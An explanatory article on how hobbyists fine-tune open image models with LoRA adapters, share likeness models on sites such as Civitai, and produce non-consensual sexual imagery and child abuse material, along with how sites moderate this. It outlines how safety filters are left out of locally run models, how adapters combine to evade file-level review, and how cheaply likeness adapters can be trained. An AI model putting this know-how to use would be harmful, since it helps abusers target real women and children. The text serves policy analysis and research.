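# How hobbyist communities spread harmful generative AI, and how model-sharing sites govern them

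## What are open image models, adapters and model-sharing sites?

An open image model is a program that turns a written description into a picture, and that anyone can download, run and alter. A large community of hobbyists has grown up around these models since 2022. They train the models further on pictures they choose, usually to get a particular drawing style or cartoon character, and share the results on websites such as Civitai, Hugging Face and Tensor.Art. Most of this is harmless, but some of it produces sexual pictures of children, or of real people who never agreed to them. Hobbyists also remove the safeguards from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Nobody can supervise what a person does with a file on their own computer, so much of the policy debate is about the sites that distribute the files.

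### What downloading a model changes

A developer trains an image model on a huge number of captioned pictures, often billions. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise, a grid of random coloured dots, and gradually turns it into an image, guided at each step by the words the user typed (the prompt). *Monet*, a survey of eight model-sharing sites, traces most modern open models to this technique or a close relative (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026).

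Training an image model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights. They encode what the model has learned about how a cat, a raincoat or a face looks, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI did not release the weights of DALL·E, its 2021 image system. Users of a system like that send a prompt over the internet and get a picture back, so the company can refuse the prompt, scan the picture or close the account. When Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, its makers published the weights. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) calls it the first open-source foundation model for turning text into images. It ran on fairly modest hardware. Stable Diffusion and its successors, such as Flux and Qwen-Image, are base models, meaning general models that other people adapt.

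Stable Diffusion came with a filter against sexual images, but the filter is a separate program, not part of the model's weights. After the model generates an image, the filter checks it, and the surrounding code shows either the image or an error message. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer controls that code and can leave the filter out.

Many people leave the safety filter out, even in public. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, examined Spaces, the pages on Hugging Face that demonstrate a model in the browser. It collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and used a language model to read the code of those that generate images or video. Only 3% of these checked their outputs, and none checked users' inputs. The audit could miss a filter outside the Space's own code, and the language model could misread a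 program. Still, these were popular pages with public code, and there is little reason to expect private users to be more careful.

A model's licence still formally applies after someone downloads the model. Stable Diffusion's licence allows research, non-commercial use and some commercial use, according to the *OIN booklet* on CTPwiki, a wiki at Aarhus University. The developer has grounds for complaint if a user breaks the licence, but the licence does not stop the program from running.

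The developer's choice of training pictures does affect what the downloaded weights can produce, since a model trained on few pictures of something tends to draw it badly. That is why the makers of LAION, the public image collection behind many of these models, withdrew and cleaned it after researchers found child abuse images in it. Wagner and Cetinic doubt that such cleaning does much to reduce harms from hobbyists' adaptations, because hobbyists train these on their own small collections of pictures, which they mostly do not disclose.

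### Fine-tunes, adapters and likeness models

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a small, chosen set of examples. The resulting model is also called a fine-tune. Companies often do this. In *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026), Character.ai, whose users invent characters and chat with them, says it wanted a model that could keep a character recognisable across styles, scenes and comic pages. No general model did this at the speed and price the company needed, so it fine-tuned the open model Qwen-Image until it met those needs.

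Hobbyists rarely need to alter a whole model because they can use an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the user loads with a base model to change what it draws. An adapter cannot generate images by itself. The most common kind is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Wagner and Cetinic counted 232,164 items on Civitai up to January 2025. About 94% were adapters (in which they include textual inversion, an older kind of add-on), and about 4% were complete models, which the community calls checkpoints.

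Some adapters, called likeness models, reproduce one identifiable real person. Their subjects are not all famous. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found one on Civitai of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Likeness models can be used for non-sexual images, such as portraits or jokes, but a user can also load one alongside another model made for pornography. 404 Media's *Dragon Ball Z Themed Competition Asks Users to Generate Images* reported that people in 2023 often combined models to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

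Such pictures are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's agreement. Nudify tools also produce NCII. They turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, so nobody has to train a model or adapter on the victim first. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a separate category, for which consent is irrelevant, and the term includes AI-generated material where the law covers it.

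None of these terms means pornography in general. Bouchaud and Semenzin say explicitly that they don't object to erotic images as such, which people can make with AI legitimately and with everyone's consent. Site statistics can obscure this distinction because they tend to group all sexual images under "not safe for work" (NSFW).

### What the hosting sites do

In *Moderating model marketplaces* (2024), Gorwa and Veale classify model-sharing sites as a new kind of platform for user-generated content, where users upload AI models and datasets that others can download, query or build on. These sites developed from code-sharing sites such as SourceForge, which opened in 1999, and GitHub, which opened in 2008.

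A hosting site stores model files and shows example images, so that visitors can see what a model does before they download it. It may also offer hosted generation, which means running the model on its own or rented servers so that users don't have to download anything. Some sites may also pay the people who make the models, or give them a way to get paid.

Hugging Face is the largest of the three sites and the least focused on images. Bouchaud and Semenzin counted over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces there in July 2026, and the company's *Hub documentation* now lists more than 3 million models and 2 million Spaces. Hugging Face (2026) reported having 13 million users in 2025. These totals also cover language, speech and other uses, so image hobbyists account for only part of them. Each model is stored in a repository, a folder that keeps a history of every change, and ideally has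 a model card, a page that explains what the model is for and where it fails. Users can run models in Spaces, many of which are free. Hugging Face has nothing like Civitai's reward economy.

Civitai, an American company founded in 2022, runs a model-sharing site focused on generating images and, increasingly, video. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024. Its front pages are galleries, where an image can include a record of the models, adapters and settings used to make it. Attractive images can therefore promote the models and adapters behind them. Visitors can download models or run them on the site, and members can also train adapters there.

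Civitai's currency, Buzz, sells at 1,000 to the dollar. Users who lack the time or skill to make a model or image they want can post a bounty, a public request that others compete to fill for a prize in Buzz. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025, and requesters had awarded the prize in 84% of them. In November 2026 Civitai added direct commissions, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which reprint the site's weekly updates. The site holds the customer's Buzz until the customer accepts the work.

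Tensor.Art opened in 2023 and combines a library of models with a generator in the browser. An undated software directory, Tools for Humans' *Tensor Art*, lists over 400,000 models and 3 million users, but these figures should be treated as rough. Early on, the site ran timed competitions that rewarded the creators whose models other people used most to generate images there, regardless of downloads. Downloads do seem to matter less on Tensor.Art. Wang and colleagues collected models that advertised something at least one major site restricts, and those on Tensor.Art averaged fewer than three downloads, against about 1,500 on Civitai and 700 on Hugging Face. These models are not typical, so the comparison only suggests that people on Tensor.Art usually run models on the site instead of downloading them.

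### Who the hobbyists are and what they make

The first hobbyists gathered on social media and the chat service Discord, mostly to experiment with art. Civitai is still somewhat like those early communities. CTPwiki's *CivitAI* describes its users as enthusiasts and amateurs, and compares the site to DeviantArt, where people display portfolios of their drawings, while Hugging Face looks more like a tool for programmers.

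The main subject of shared models is invented characters. Wagner and Cetinic found that creators had tagged half of their models "character", about a third "anime" and 29% "woman". Many of the thirty most downloaded adapters in January 2025 had mundane uses. About a third suppressed common flaws such as mangled hands, and others added fine detail, imitated Chinese ink painting or turned people into collectable toys. But several were for drawing genitals and sexual poses, and one of the ten most popular had a name that advertised nudification.

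Adult content is a large part of the hobby. In a study of more than 40 million images on Civitai, Wagner and Cetinic found that the NSFW share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Not all of these images are pornographic. Elsewhere in the study, they count everything rated above PG, the site's mildest rating, as NSFW, and the next rating, PG-13, covers revealing clothes and light gore. The figures also exclude images people make at home and never post. Sexual pictures of invented adults are legal in many countries, though not everywhere.

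About 15% of the adapters in the same study carried Civitai's label for models of real people, before the site banned such models in 2025. Even this minority is a concern, because one adapter can produce any number of pictures.

### The file, the page and the output

A model-sharing site can act separately on a model's file, the page that presents it, and the output it generates on the site. Gorwa and Veale recount an early case at Hugging Face that involved all three. In 2022 the researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful board on the forum 4chan, and uploaded it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, disliked the model but at first offered to leave it up if Kilcher put more warnings on its page and switched off the interactive demonstration and one-click deployment. The staff later blocked access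 to the model file completely.

Model files are the hardest of these to judge. A moderator can look at a photograph and see what is wrong with it, but Gorwa and Veale describe a model as both a container of content and a tool, and the same model of a person's likeness can be used for a birthday card or for abuse. A site can refuse or delete a file, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai has no control over how people use them.

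The page consists of the title, tags, description and example images, which help people find the file and make them want it. A site can change all of these without changing the file. Civitai now runs a second site for mature content alongside its main one, and since November 2026 creators have been able to give a model a different title, description and cover image on each site. Software checks the main site's version for mature content. According to Releasebot, both pages still belong to one model with one set of files, so a page without explicit content can offer the same file that an explicit page advertises on the other site.

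A model-sharing site can control what users generate when the images are generated on its own servers or a contractor's. In 2023, Civitai used a contractor called OctoML. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, after reporters found users making images that OctoML staff thought might count as child pornography, OctoML added a filter that stopped Civitai's users from generating sexually explicit images, and then ended the relationship. Civitai also began to block nude images of certain celebrities. Neither company could have imposed these restrictions on someone running the same model on a home computer, because a site can control those images only if they are posted there.

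## How does a small fine-tune give a general model a harmful ability?

A general image model has already learned what faces, bodies, skin and light look like. It usually can't draw a particular private person, because its training data included few or no pictures of them, and it may be bad at explicit scenes. An adapter can be small because it only has to add what the base model lacks, such as that person's likeness.

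### A small correction to a large matrix

Most of a model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, is one example. It divides a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and describes each patch with a list of 3,072 numbers, according to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), which is based on the source code. A typical layer multiplies the list for one patch, x, by a matrix, W, to get a new list, h. If both lists have 3,072 numbers, W has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million weights.

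Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of these, in every layer, and produces a file as large as the original model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, which they developed at Microsoft for language models. They freeze W, so that training never changes it, and add a correction made from two thin matrices, A and B:

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

In the last term, A first reduces the 3,072 numbers in x to a much shorter list of r numbers, where r is the "rank" in low-rank adaptation. B then expands the short list back to 3,072 numbers. The fraction α/r scales this correction, where α is a constant that the trainer picks, and the layer adds the scaled correction to its usual output. B starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter doesn't change the layer's output.

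With a rank of 16, A and B each have 16 × 3,072 = 49,152 numbers, or 98,304 in total. That is about 1% of the 9,437,184 numbers in W. An adapter contains a pair like this for each matrix it alters, so if it leaves many matrices unchanged, its share of the whole model is even smaller. Hu and colleagues shrank the file for an adapted version of GPT-3, a large language model, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take up 35 terabytes as complete models, but about 354 gigabytes as one shared model with a hundred adapters. Such small files let a site like Civitai store hundreds of thousands of adapters and a hobbyist collect dozens.

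To train a likeness adapter, a program adds noise to a picture of the person and has the model estimate how to remove it. The program measures the error and adjusts A and B slightly to reduce it, then repeats this many times with different pictures and amounts of noise. The clothes, background and lighting vary between pictures while the face stays the same, so the adapter mostly learns the face. The same procedure would produce a watercolour adapter if the pictures were watercolours, or a pornographic one if they were pornographic.

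### Why so little training is enough

An adapter with a rank of 16 can capture a face, even though in each layer it can respond to only 16 combinations of the input numbers and push the output in only 16 directions.

Hu and colleagues measured how strong the original weights in one of GPT-3's middle layers were in the directions that a rank-4 adapter had changed. The strength was 0.32 on their measure, compared with 0.02 for random directions and about 62 for the whole weight matrix. The original weights were therefore weak in the adapter's directions, though stronger than in random ones, and the adapter's own change was about 21 times as strong as the original weights there. They concluded that an adapter may mainly amplify features that the base model learned in its general training but did not emphasise.

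This was one layer of a language model, and image models may differ, but the result fits what likeness adapters do. A model trained on millions of faces already has features for traits such as jaw shape and eye spacing, so the adapter only has to combine them to match one person. Hu and colleagues did not expect a low rank to work for every task. They thought retraining the whole model could work better if the new task were in a language the model had never seen. An adapter should therefore work best when the base model already has most of the ability, which is one argument for filtering sexual images out of the base model's training data.

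About 60% of the Civitai bounties that Ghosh and colleagues collected asked for a LoRA adapter. Most of the tools people requested were for steering models towards content the models were not trained to generate.

A likeness adapter therefore takes little data or computing to make. *Deepfakes on Demand*, the Oxford study that counted almost 35,000 likeness models, reports that one can be made with as few as 20 images, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes. The study took these figures from model descriptions and online tutorials, not from its own training runs. The 15-minute figure comes from a YouTube video whose maker had some reason to make the process sound easy, and some of the most popular models used around 200 images. But even if training took several hours, the policy problem would be much the same.

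Low-rank adaptation saves graphics memory because the program doesn't have to track how to adjust the frozen weights. For GPT-3, this cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The base model still has to fit in memory, so training takes an expensive gaming card. Someone without such a card can train on a hosting site instead. Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 adapters of all kinds on its site in 2024 (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Video Deepfake Abuse*).

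DreamBooth, a method that came out in September 2022, needed only three to five pictures, so 20 is not a technical minimum. It teaches a model to associate an unusual word with one subject, which the user can then generate by putting that word in a prompt. The original version altered the whole model, so each new person required another very large file. Smaller files were the later change that mattered most for sharing.

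### Why adapters combine

A user can combine two adapters because each one adds a correction to a layer's usual output. For example, the layer can add one adapter's correction for a face and another's for a drawing style. Each adapter gets its own weight, so the user can make the style stronger and the likeness weaker, or the reverse. *ZipLoRA* (2023), a paper on putting a chosen subject into a chosen style, describes this weighted sum as the most common way to combine adapters. The makers of the two adapters need not know of each other, and the user doesn't need the pictures either adapter was trained on.

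Hobbyists can combine adapters for harmless work, such as drawing the same invented character in ink, in oils or as a plastic toy without training an adapter for every version. The same method works when one adapter reproduces a real woman's face and the other produces a sexual act. Before Civitai banned likeness models, 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* reported finding such images on the site, on its Discord server and elsewhere.

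Civitai's rules at that time allowed both components but banned the images they could produce together. The site prohibited showing real people in any "mature or suggestive context", but it applied this rule only to what visitors could see, such as example images. *Deepfakes on Demand* calls this a loophole. A likeness model whose example images were not mature or suggestive did not strictly break the rule, even if the model could also generate images that were.

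Reviewing each file more strictly would not have closed the loophole, because users can combine files. Suppose a site hosts 1,000 likeness adapters and 1,000 adapters for sexual content involving invented adults. A moderator could review all 2,000 files and correctly find that none contains both a real person and a sexual act, but users could still pair them in a million ways. If the base model can already draw nudity, users may need only a likeness adapter and a prompt.

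Automatic scanning has the same limitation. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, describe a method that feeds random noise through a model with an adapter loaded and classifies the adapter from the model's internal activity. It can detect adapters specialised for child sexual abuse material without producing any images, which would usually be a crime. But because the method detects a category of content, an adapter that has learned only a woman's face would pass, which is the correct result if the test is what that file contains. Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, see a similar gap in the law, since offences that cover image "generators" may assume that a single file or program holds the whole ability.

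A site has two main choices. If it runs the models itself, it can check which adapters a user combines. Or it can ban one of the components entirely, as Civitai did with likeness models, but it then loses the harmless uses too.

Combined adapters can interfere with each other because they act on the same layers but were trained separately. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) warn in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* that loading adapters for several people at once can mix up their features and lower the quality of the picture. This inconveniences abusers but is a weak safeguard, since they can generate many pictures and keep the best one.

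### Why adapters age

The correction BA works only when added to the W it was trained with. At a minimum, the sizes have to match. Older versions of Stable Diffusion use a design called a U-Net, while FLUX.1 uses a transformer, the design behind most language models. An adapter for one therefore has no corresponding matrices to attach to in the other. Even if two models had matrices of the same size, the 500th number in a list might relate to skin texture in one and to the edge of a shadow in the other. The adapter's corrections would then be close to random.

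Adapters often work on other fine-tunes of the same base model because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so hobbyists sort adapters by base-model family. Someone generally has to retrain an adapter to use it with a different family. Ren and colleagues had to train a separate adapter of each person for each open model they tested.

An old adapter still works for anyone who has kept its base model, though it falls behind what newer models can do. In early 2026, Cui, Wu and Zhang examined 4,216 models that users of a 4chan board had linked to (*From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026). The most common base was SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion (36%), followed by Flux (30%). SDXL also appeared to be the source of 36% of the fully synthetic sexual images of celebrities on the board, but only 18% of those showing other people. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to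 the many celebrity adapters that exist for SDXL. This suggests that a large library of adapters can keep an old base model in use.

A hosting site that bans likeness models therefore removes existing files, which other people may have copied, and also keeps hobbyists from rebuilding the collection there each time a better base model comes out. The second effect should matter more as the old files age, but it is weaker for anyone who still has the training pictures, because they can retrain an adapter privately at the low cost described above.

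The dependence on one base model may not last either. Phota Labs, where Ren and colleagues work, sells a system that builds a profile of a person once and then uses it with several image models, including ones whose weights are not public. If hobbyists had something similar, a file of someone's likeness would no longer become outdated along with the base model it was made for.

### One photograph instead of a likeness model

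More importantly, many newer models don't need a file of the person. The user supplies a photograph and an instruction, such as "put this man on a beach", and the model takes the man's appearance from the photograph.

*FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) describes a model of this kind, which both generates and edits pictures. The model converts the photograph into lists of numbers, one for each patch, and joins them to the lists for the picture it is making. Its attention mechanism, which lets each patch draw on information from the others, can then carry the shape of a nose or the colour of an eye from the photograph into the new picture. The person's likeness is part of the input, like the prompt, so the model's weights don't change and the process creates no separate likeness model that users could upload or share, or that a site could ban.

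Video models can do something similar by animating a photograph used as a reference frame. Some hobbyists' fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion work as nudify tools that need only a single photograph. In a small test by Bouchaud and Semenzin, popular editing models on Hugging Face did this without any special adapter.

This widens the range of possible victims. Twenty clear pictures of a classmate are harder to find than twenty of an actress, but nearly everyone has one photograph online. Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the sexual AI images and videos on the 4chan board showed people who were not celebrities, which they contrast with 4.7% in earlier research. That comparison exaggerates the change because some of the earlier work covered a site that allowed only celebrities as targets, while the 4chan board takes requests for anyone. The program that sorted celebrities from others also misclassified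 12% of a test sample.

A comparison within the study is more convincing. The choice of image model depended heavily on whether the target was famous, as the SDXL figures show. The difference was smaller for videos, where the most common model, Wan, accounted for 61% of celebrity videos and 71% of the others. One would expect this if fame matters less when a single photograph of the target is enough.

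A photograph is an imperfect substitute for a likeness adapter because it doesn't show the other side of the face, so the model has to guess. In tests with about 300 people, Ren and colleagues found that likeness got worse over repeated edits, when the person was small in the picture, and when several people appeared together. Their company sells a remedy, so they may overstate the problem, but *FLUX.1 Kontext* also reports that too many successive edits damage the image. These limits matter less to someone who wants to humiliate a classmate, because one recognisable picture is enough. Likeness adapters probably remain attractive to people who want hundreds of consistent pictures of one celebrity from every angle.

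Rules against likeness models therefore still cover some cases, mainly those of famous women, but they do little for a private person whose photograph someone takes from social media and puts straight into an editing model. A hosting site never receives that photograph unless it also runs the model. The site may still host an editing model or adapter that can produce nudity, but that file contains no trace of any victim.

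It is also harder to write a rule for editing operations than for likeness models. Makers usually name a likeness model after its subject, so a moderator can often recognise one from the title. Undressing someone in a photograph relies on ordinary editing operations, such as replacing one region of a picture, which people also use to change a jacket or remove a stranger from the background. Mai and colleagues add that testing each operation separately can mislead, because an editing function can restore a model's ability to draw nudity after its developers thought they had removed it.

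## Who makes and requests these models, and how many are there?

Civitai banned likeness models in May 2025, and the best counts of them come from the months just before. At that time, the site hosted about 34,000, mostly of women, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Most of the evidence about who made and requested these models comes from three studies, all of which describe Civitai before the ban. They rely on data the site published, such as names, tags, ratings and download counts, and none of the researchers interviewed users.

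### Two counts of about 34,000

For *Deepfakes on Demand*, three Oxford researchers collected every model on Civitai that its creator had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. The 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and 80% were also tagged as LoRA adapters. Almost all were meant to produce photorealistic images of an identifiable person, who was usually named in the model's title.

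Wagner and Cetinic used Civitai's "person of interest" label instead of the "Celebrity" tag, and found 33,804 adapters with that label among the 231,252 models they collected up to January 2025. They first released the study in 2025 and published it in *Big Data & Society* in 2026. Their total is reassuringly close to the one based on the "Celebrity" tag, but both come from the same site's records, and neither study checked how far the two sets overlap.

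There are fewer people depicted than models, because a popular actress can have many adapters. To count them, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file names and used three language models to identify each person. They kept an entry only if at least two of the language models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. After merging duplicates, they counted 8,243 people. Language models can only identify people with a public record, so this method misses the least known, and the true number is probably higher by an unknown amount.

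The number of likeness models was growing quickly. The first "Celebrity" model appeared in November 2022, and users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. The number jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out. The timing alone is weak evidence of a link, since new models appear on the site all the time, but the Oxford researchers also examined a second set of models. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Flux", "SD" or "Stable Diffusion" in the name, dropped the ones that few people used, and sorted the remaining 15,349 by hand, using their names and descriptions. On Civitai, 35% of the Flux adapters reproduced a real person, compared with 11% of the Stable Diffusion ones. Among Flux adapters uploaded in December 2024, the share was 44%.

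Some of this growth probably came from hobbyists remaking existing adapters. A hobbyist who wanted the same actress in Flux had to train a new adapter, which raised the total without affecting anyone new. The Oxford researchers instead stress that Flux made better pictures and was cheap to adapt. Both explanations could be true, but the study can't separate them because it didn't track individual subjects from one base model to the next.

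Hugging Face had far fewer likeness models at the time. The hand-sorted set included 197 there and 1,884 on Civitai.

A newer count of likeness models is 97% lower. Wang and colleagues surveyed eight sites up to the end of May 2026 and found 23,947 models that advertised something a major site restricts, but only 935 of these advertised the likeness of a real person. Civitai's ban explains some of the difference, but so does the method. Wang and colleagues searched for 99 keywords taken from the sites' own rules, which can easily miss an adapter whose title is just a woman's name. They also counted each version of a model, and each copy on another site, as a separate model, which raises the total. The two counts therefore can't show how much the number of likeness models has changed or how many remain.

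### Mostly women, and not only on Civitai

Every measure of gender in the three studies points the same way.

| What the researchers counted | Women | Men | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a sample of all Civitai images | 86% | 14% | Wagner and Cetinic |
| Real people requested in bounties | 90% | 10% | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Likeness models in the hand-sorted set | 96% | 4% | *Deepfakes on Demand* |
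| The 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models | 97% | 1% | *Deepfakes on Demand* |
| Civitai downloads of hand-sorted likeness models | 98% | 2% | *Deepfakes on Demand* |

(The other two of the 100 most downloaded models depicted mixed groups.)

As the first row shows, Civitai's users mostly made pictures of women, real or invented, so some imbalance among likeness models is to be expected. But the likeness models were skewed more heavily toward women than the site as a whole, and their downloads more heavily still.

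Users also portrayed women and men differently in the image sample. Wagner and Cetinic ran a program that estimates age and gender on about 40,000 images, and it detected 29,073 people. Its age estimates averaged 24 for the women and 31 for the men. Civitai had rated 85% of the images of women above PG, its mildest rating, compared with 74% of the images of men. Part of that gap may be an error, because the rating software is more likely to mislabel a picture as explicit if it shows a woman. But the gap is much bigger in creators' own tags. Of the models tagged "woman", 21% were also tagged "sexy", compared with only 1.3% of those tagged "man".

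Most of the people whose likenesses users copied were performers. Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 46 depicted people from film and television, 25 musicians, 14 adult performers and 13 internet personalities. Wagner and Cetinic found that actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. The most common countries in their data were the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the Oxford study, also lists China and Korea for the most popular models.

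The "Celebrity" tag covered people with very different amounts of fame. More than 1,100 of the models had a tag for Instagram, 504 for YouTube, 317 for the streaming site Twitch and 287 for TikTok. The Oxford researchers looked at some of these and thought that some of the subjects, including the woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, could not be called celebrities.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that actresses are vulnerable because so many pictures of them are online. That is a good explanation of why users chose actresses over dentists, but not of why they chose them over actors. Members of parliament are a useful comparison because both sexes have official portraits and appear in the news. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, audited 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union. Deepfake pornography depicted, or had some association with, 138 of the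 women (one in fourteen) and nine of the men (one in five hundred). After adjusting for age, prominence, political leaning and other differences, women were 33 times as likely to be affected. The imbalance on Civitai is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to that site's users.

### How many were for sexual images?

Nobody knows what share of the likeness models were used to make sexual images. Very few creators said openly that their models were for this purpose. Of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models, only 77 had the tag "nude" and 46 the tag "nsfw". But 4,998 had the tag "sexy", and 2,975 had a tag identifying the subject as a porn performer.

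These tags could understate or overstate a model's sexual content. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a good reason to leave out explicit tags. But Wagner and Cetinic think popular tags probably make a model easier to find, so some uploaders may have added "sexy" to everything. Some uploaders were franker in their descriptions, and one explained that the model had learned from explicit pictures and would tend to produce them. Other uploaders asked people not to make sexual images, but did nothing technical to stop them.

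Download counts don't show what people did with the files. For ethical reasons, the Oxford researchers didn't generate any images with the models, so they couldn't test what the models would produce.

An adapter file can contain the captions its maker used in training to describe the pictures. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded items on Civitai, and among those with readable captions, about half included at least one sexual term. About 5.6% included terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. A single tag is weak evidence of what a maker wanted, because hobbyists rarely write captions by hand. Most use a program that tags the pictures for them, and the most popular programs were trained on images from Danbooru, an anime image site with many sexual tags. Such a program can put a sexual tag on a fairly ordinary photograph. The captions are still good evidence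 that sexual material is common in the training sets.

Searching for suggestive words has a similar problem. Kamachee and colleagues found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that matched terms people often use as code for abusive material. Some of the terms were as ordinary as "realistic" and "girl", and the researchers acknowledge that a term alone doesn't confirm what a model is for. Wang and colleagues used a language model to analyze each page's title, tags, description and example content, and counted 1,105 models that advertised minors in sexual contexts. I trust that figure more as a measure of what pages advertise, though it too counts versions and copies separately.

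Private people are the hardest to identify in data of this kind. A teenager who trains an adapter on a classmate is unlikely to tag it "Celebrity", and may never upload it. Two studies of 4chan, both from after the ban, used different methods and got very different results. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) used software to label the text of 282,154 posts from June to November 2025, without looking at images. The software labelled 6,098 posts as requests for celebrities and only 190 as requests for people the poster knew or other private individuals. Cui and colleagues examined the pictures and videos, and found that more than half showed people who were not celebrities. The two teams didn't measure the same thing, but one likely reason for the gap is that a user can post a photograph of an unknown woman without writing who she is.

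### What people asked for

Bounties, which Civitai introduced in late 2023, are better evidence of demand because requesters have to say what they want and usually add example pictures.

404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported soon afterwards that many of the bounties were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a private person with no significant online presence. An Instagram influencer who found that someone had posted a bounty for her likeness said she was very afraid of what it could become and called it "beyond hurtful".

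Ghosh and colleagues later found that 323 of the 4,847 bounties they collected, or about 7%, were for depictions of real people. Of these, 290 were for women, 32 for men and one for a non-binary person. Bounties for fictional characters were much more common, at 30% of the total.

About 48% of the bounties were "not safe for work", and the weekly share passed half in September 2024. Ghosh and colleagues used a broad definition, counting a bounty if any example picture was rated R or above or if the text asked for adult content. Civitai's R rating covers graphic violence as well as partial nudity. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged sexual content in 23% of the bounties that had example pictures. So roughly a quarter to a half of the requests were sexual, depending on the definition.

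Only 24 of the 323 requests for real people were openly explicit, which is probably an undercount. The language model that sorted the bounties refused to process very explicit pictures, so the researchers gave it only the title and description of bounties with adult-rated pictures. It would have missed any of these that showed a real woman without naming her. Some of the other 299 requests may also have been meant for pornography. As with uploaded likeness models, someone could follow Civitai's rules by posting only clothed examples, then use the finished adapter to make pornography privately.

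In four cases, the requester claimed to be asking for pictures of themselves or their spouse. One requester made this claim only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. The claims may have been true, but the site had no way for a supposed wife to confirm that she had agreed.

### Would banning the busiest users work?

*Deepfakes on Demand* counted 2,804 accounts that had uploaded "Celebrity" models, with an average of 12 models each. About half of the accounts (1,397) had uploaded just one. The most prolific had uploaded 975, which is more than one a day even if it started in the month that Civitai opened.

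The Oxford researchers suggest that banning prolific uploaders could help reduce the supply. A site could ignore the half of uploaders who had only one model each and still deal with 96% of the models. But that leaves about 1,400 accounts, a large number for a core group, and banning the busiest one would have removed under 3% of the models. The study doesn't report how the models were distributed among these accounts, so it's unclear whether 50 accounts or 500 produced most of them, and the case for bans is much stronger if it was 50.

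Ghosh and colleagues measured the concentration of requesters more precisely, with the Gini coefficient. Economists often use this number to describe inequality of income. If xᵢ is the number of bounties that user i posted, and there are n users, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

The top of the fraction adds up the differences between every pair of users, and the bottom scales the result. G is 0 if everyone posted the same number of bounties, and close to 1 if one person in a large group posted them all. Suppose four users posted one bounty each and a fifth posted six. Each of the four differs from the fifth by 5, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the top is 4 × 5 × 2 = 40. The bottom is 2 × 5 users × 10 bounties = 100, so G is 0.4.

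The real figures were close to those in this example. G was 0.45 for requests for real people, 0.41 for safe-for-work bounties and 0.37 for bounties that were not safe for work. The busiest 20% of requesters posted 56%, 53% and 49% of the requests in these groups, respectively. With only 323 requests for real people, a handful of busy accounts could have produced these modest differences. Demand was somewhat concentrated, but no more than one would expect of many hobbies.

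Uploading was at least slightly more concentrated. Half the accounts uploaded one model each, and if all the others except the busiest had uploaded the same number, G would be 0.47. Any variation among those other accounts would raise it.

If Civitai had kept the busiest fifth of requesters off the site from the start, it would have prevented at most 56% of the requests for real people. In practice it would have prevented fewer, because a site can't tell who will be prolific until they have posted several times, and a banned user can open another account. Ghosh and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that a site could first review the accounts that make frequent requests. This seems sensible, since it takes little effort and doesn't depend on those accounts making all the requests.

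Concentration among uploaders is also a poor measure of harm to any one person. If someone who uploads many models of actresses disappears, someone else will probably make models of the same actresses. But someone who makes a single model of a person they know may do more damage with it than a prolific uploader does with hundreds, and a rule aimed at prolific accounts would not apply to someone who makes only one.

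Banning accounts is even less useful on 4chan, where people post without accounts. In the threads that Medeiros and colleagues studied, over 95% of posts were anonymous. Ten users wrote 66% of the posts that had a username, a far higher concentration than in Civitai's bounties.

### Money, status and private use

Tips earned the makers of likeness models so little that few people would train hundreds of adapters for the money. Users can tip creators in Buzz, and all the "Celebrity" models together had received almost 1.5 million Buzz, or roughly $1,500, after almost 15 million downloads. That is about 4 cents per model and 53 cents per uploader.

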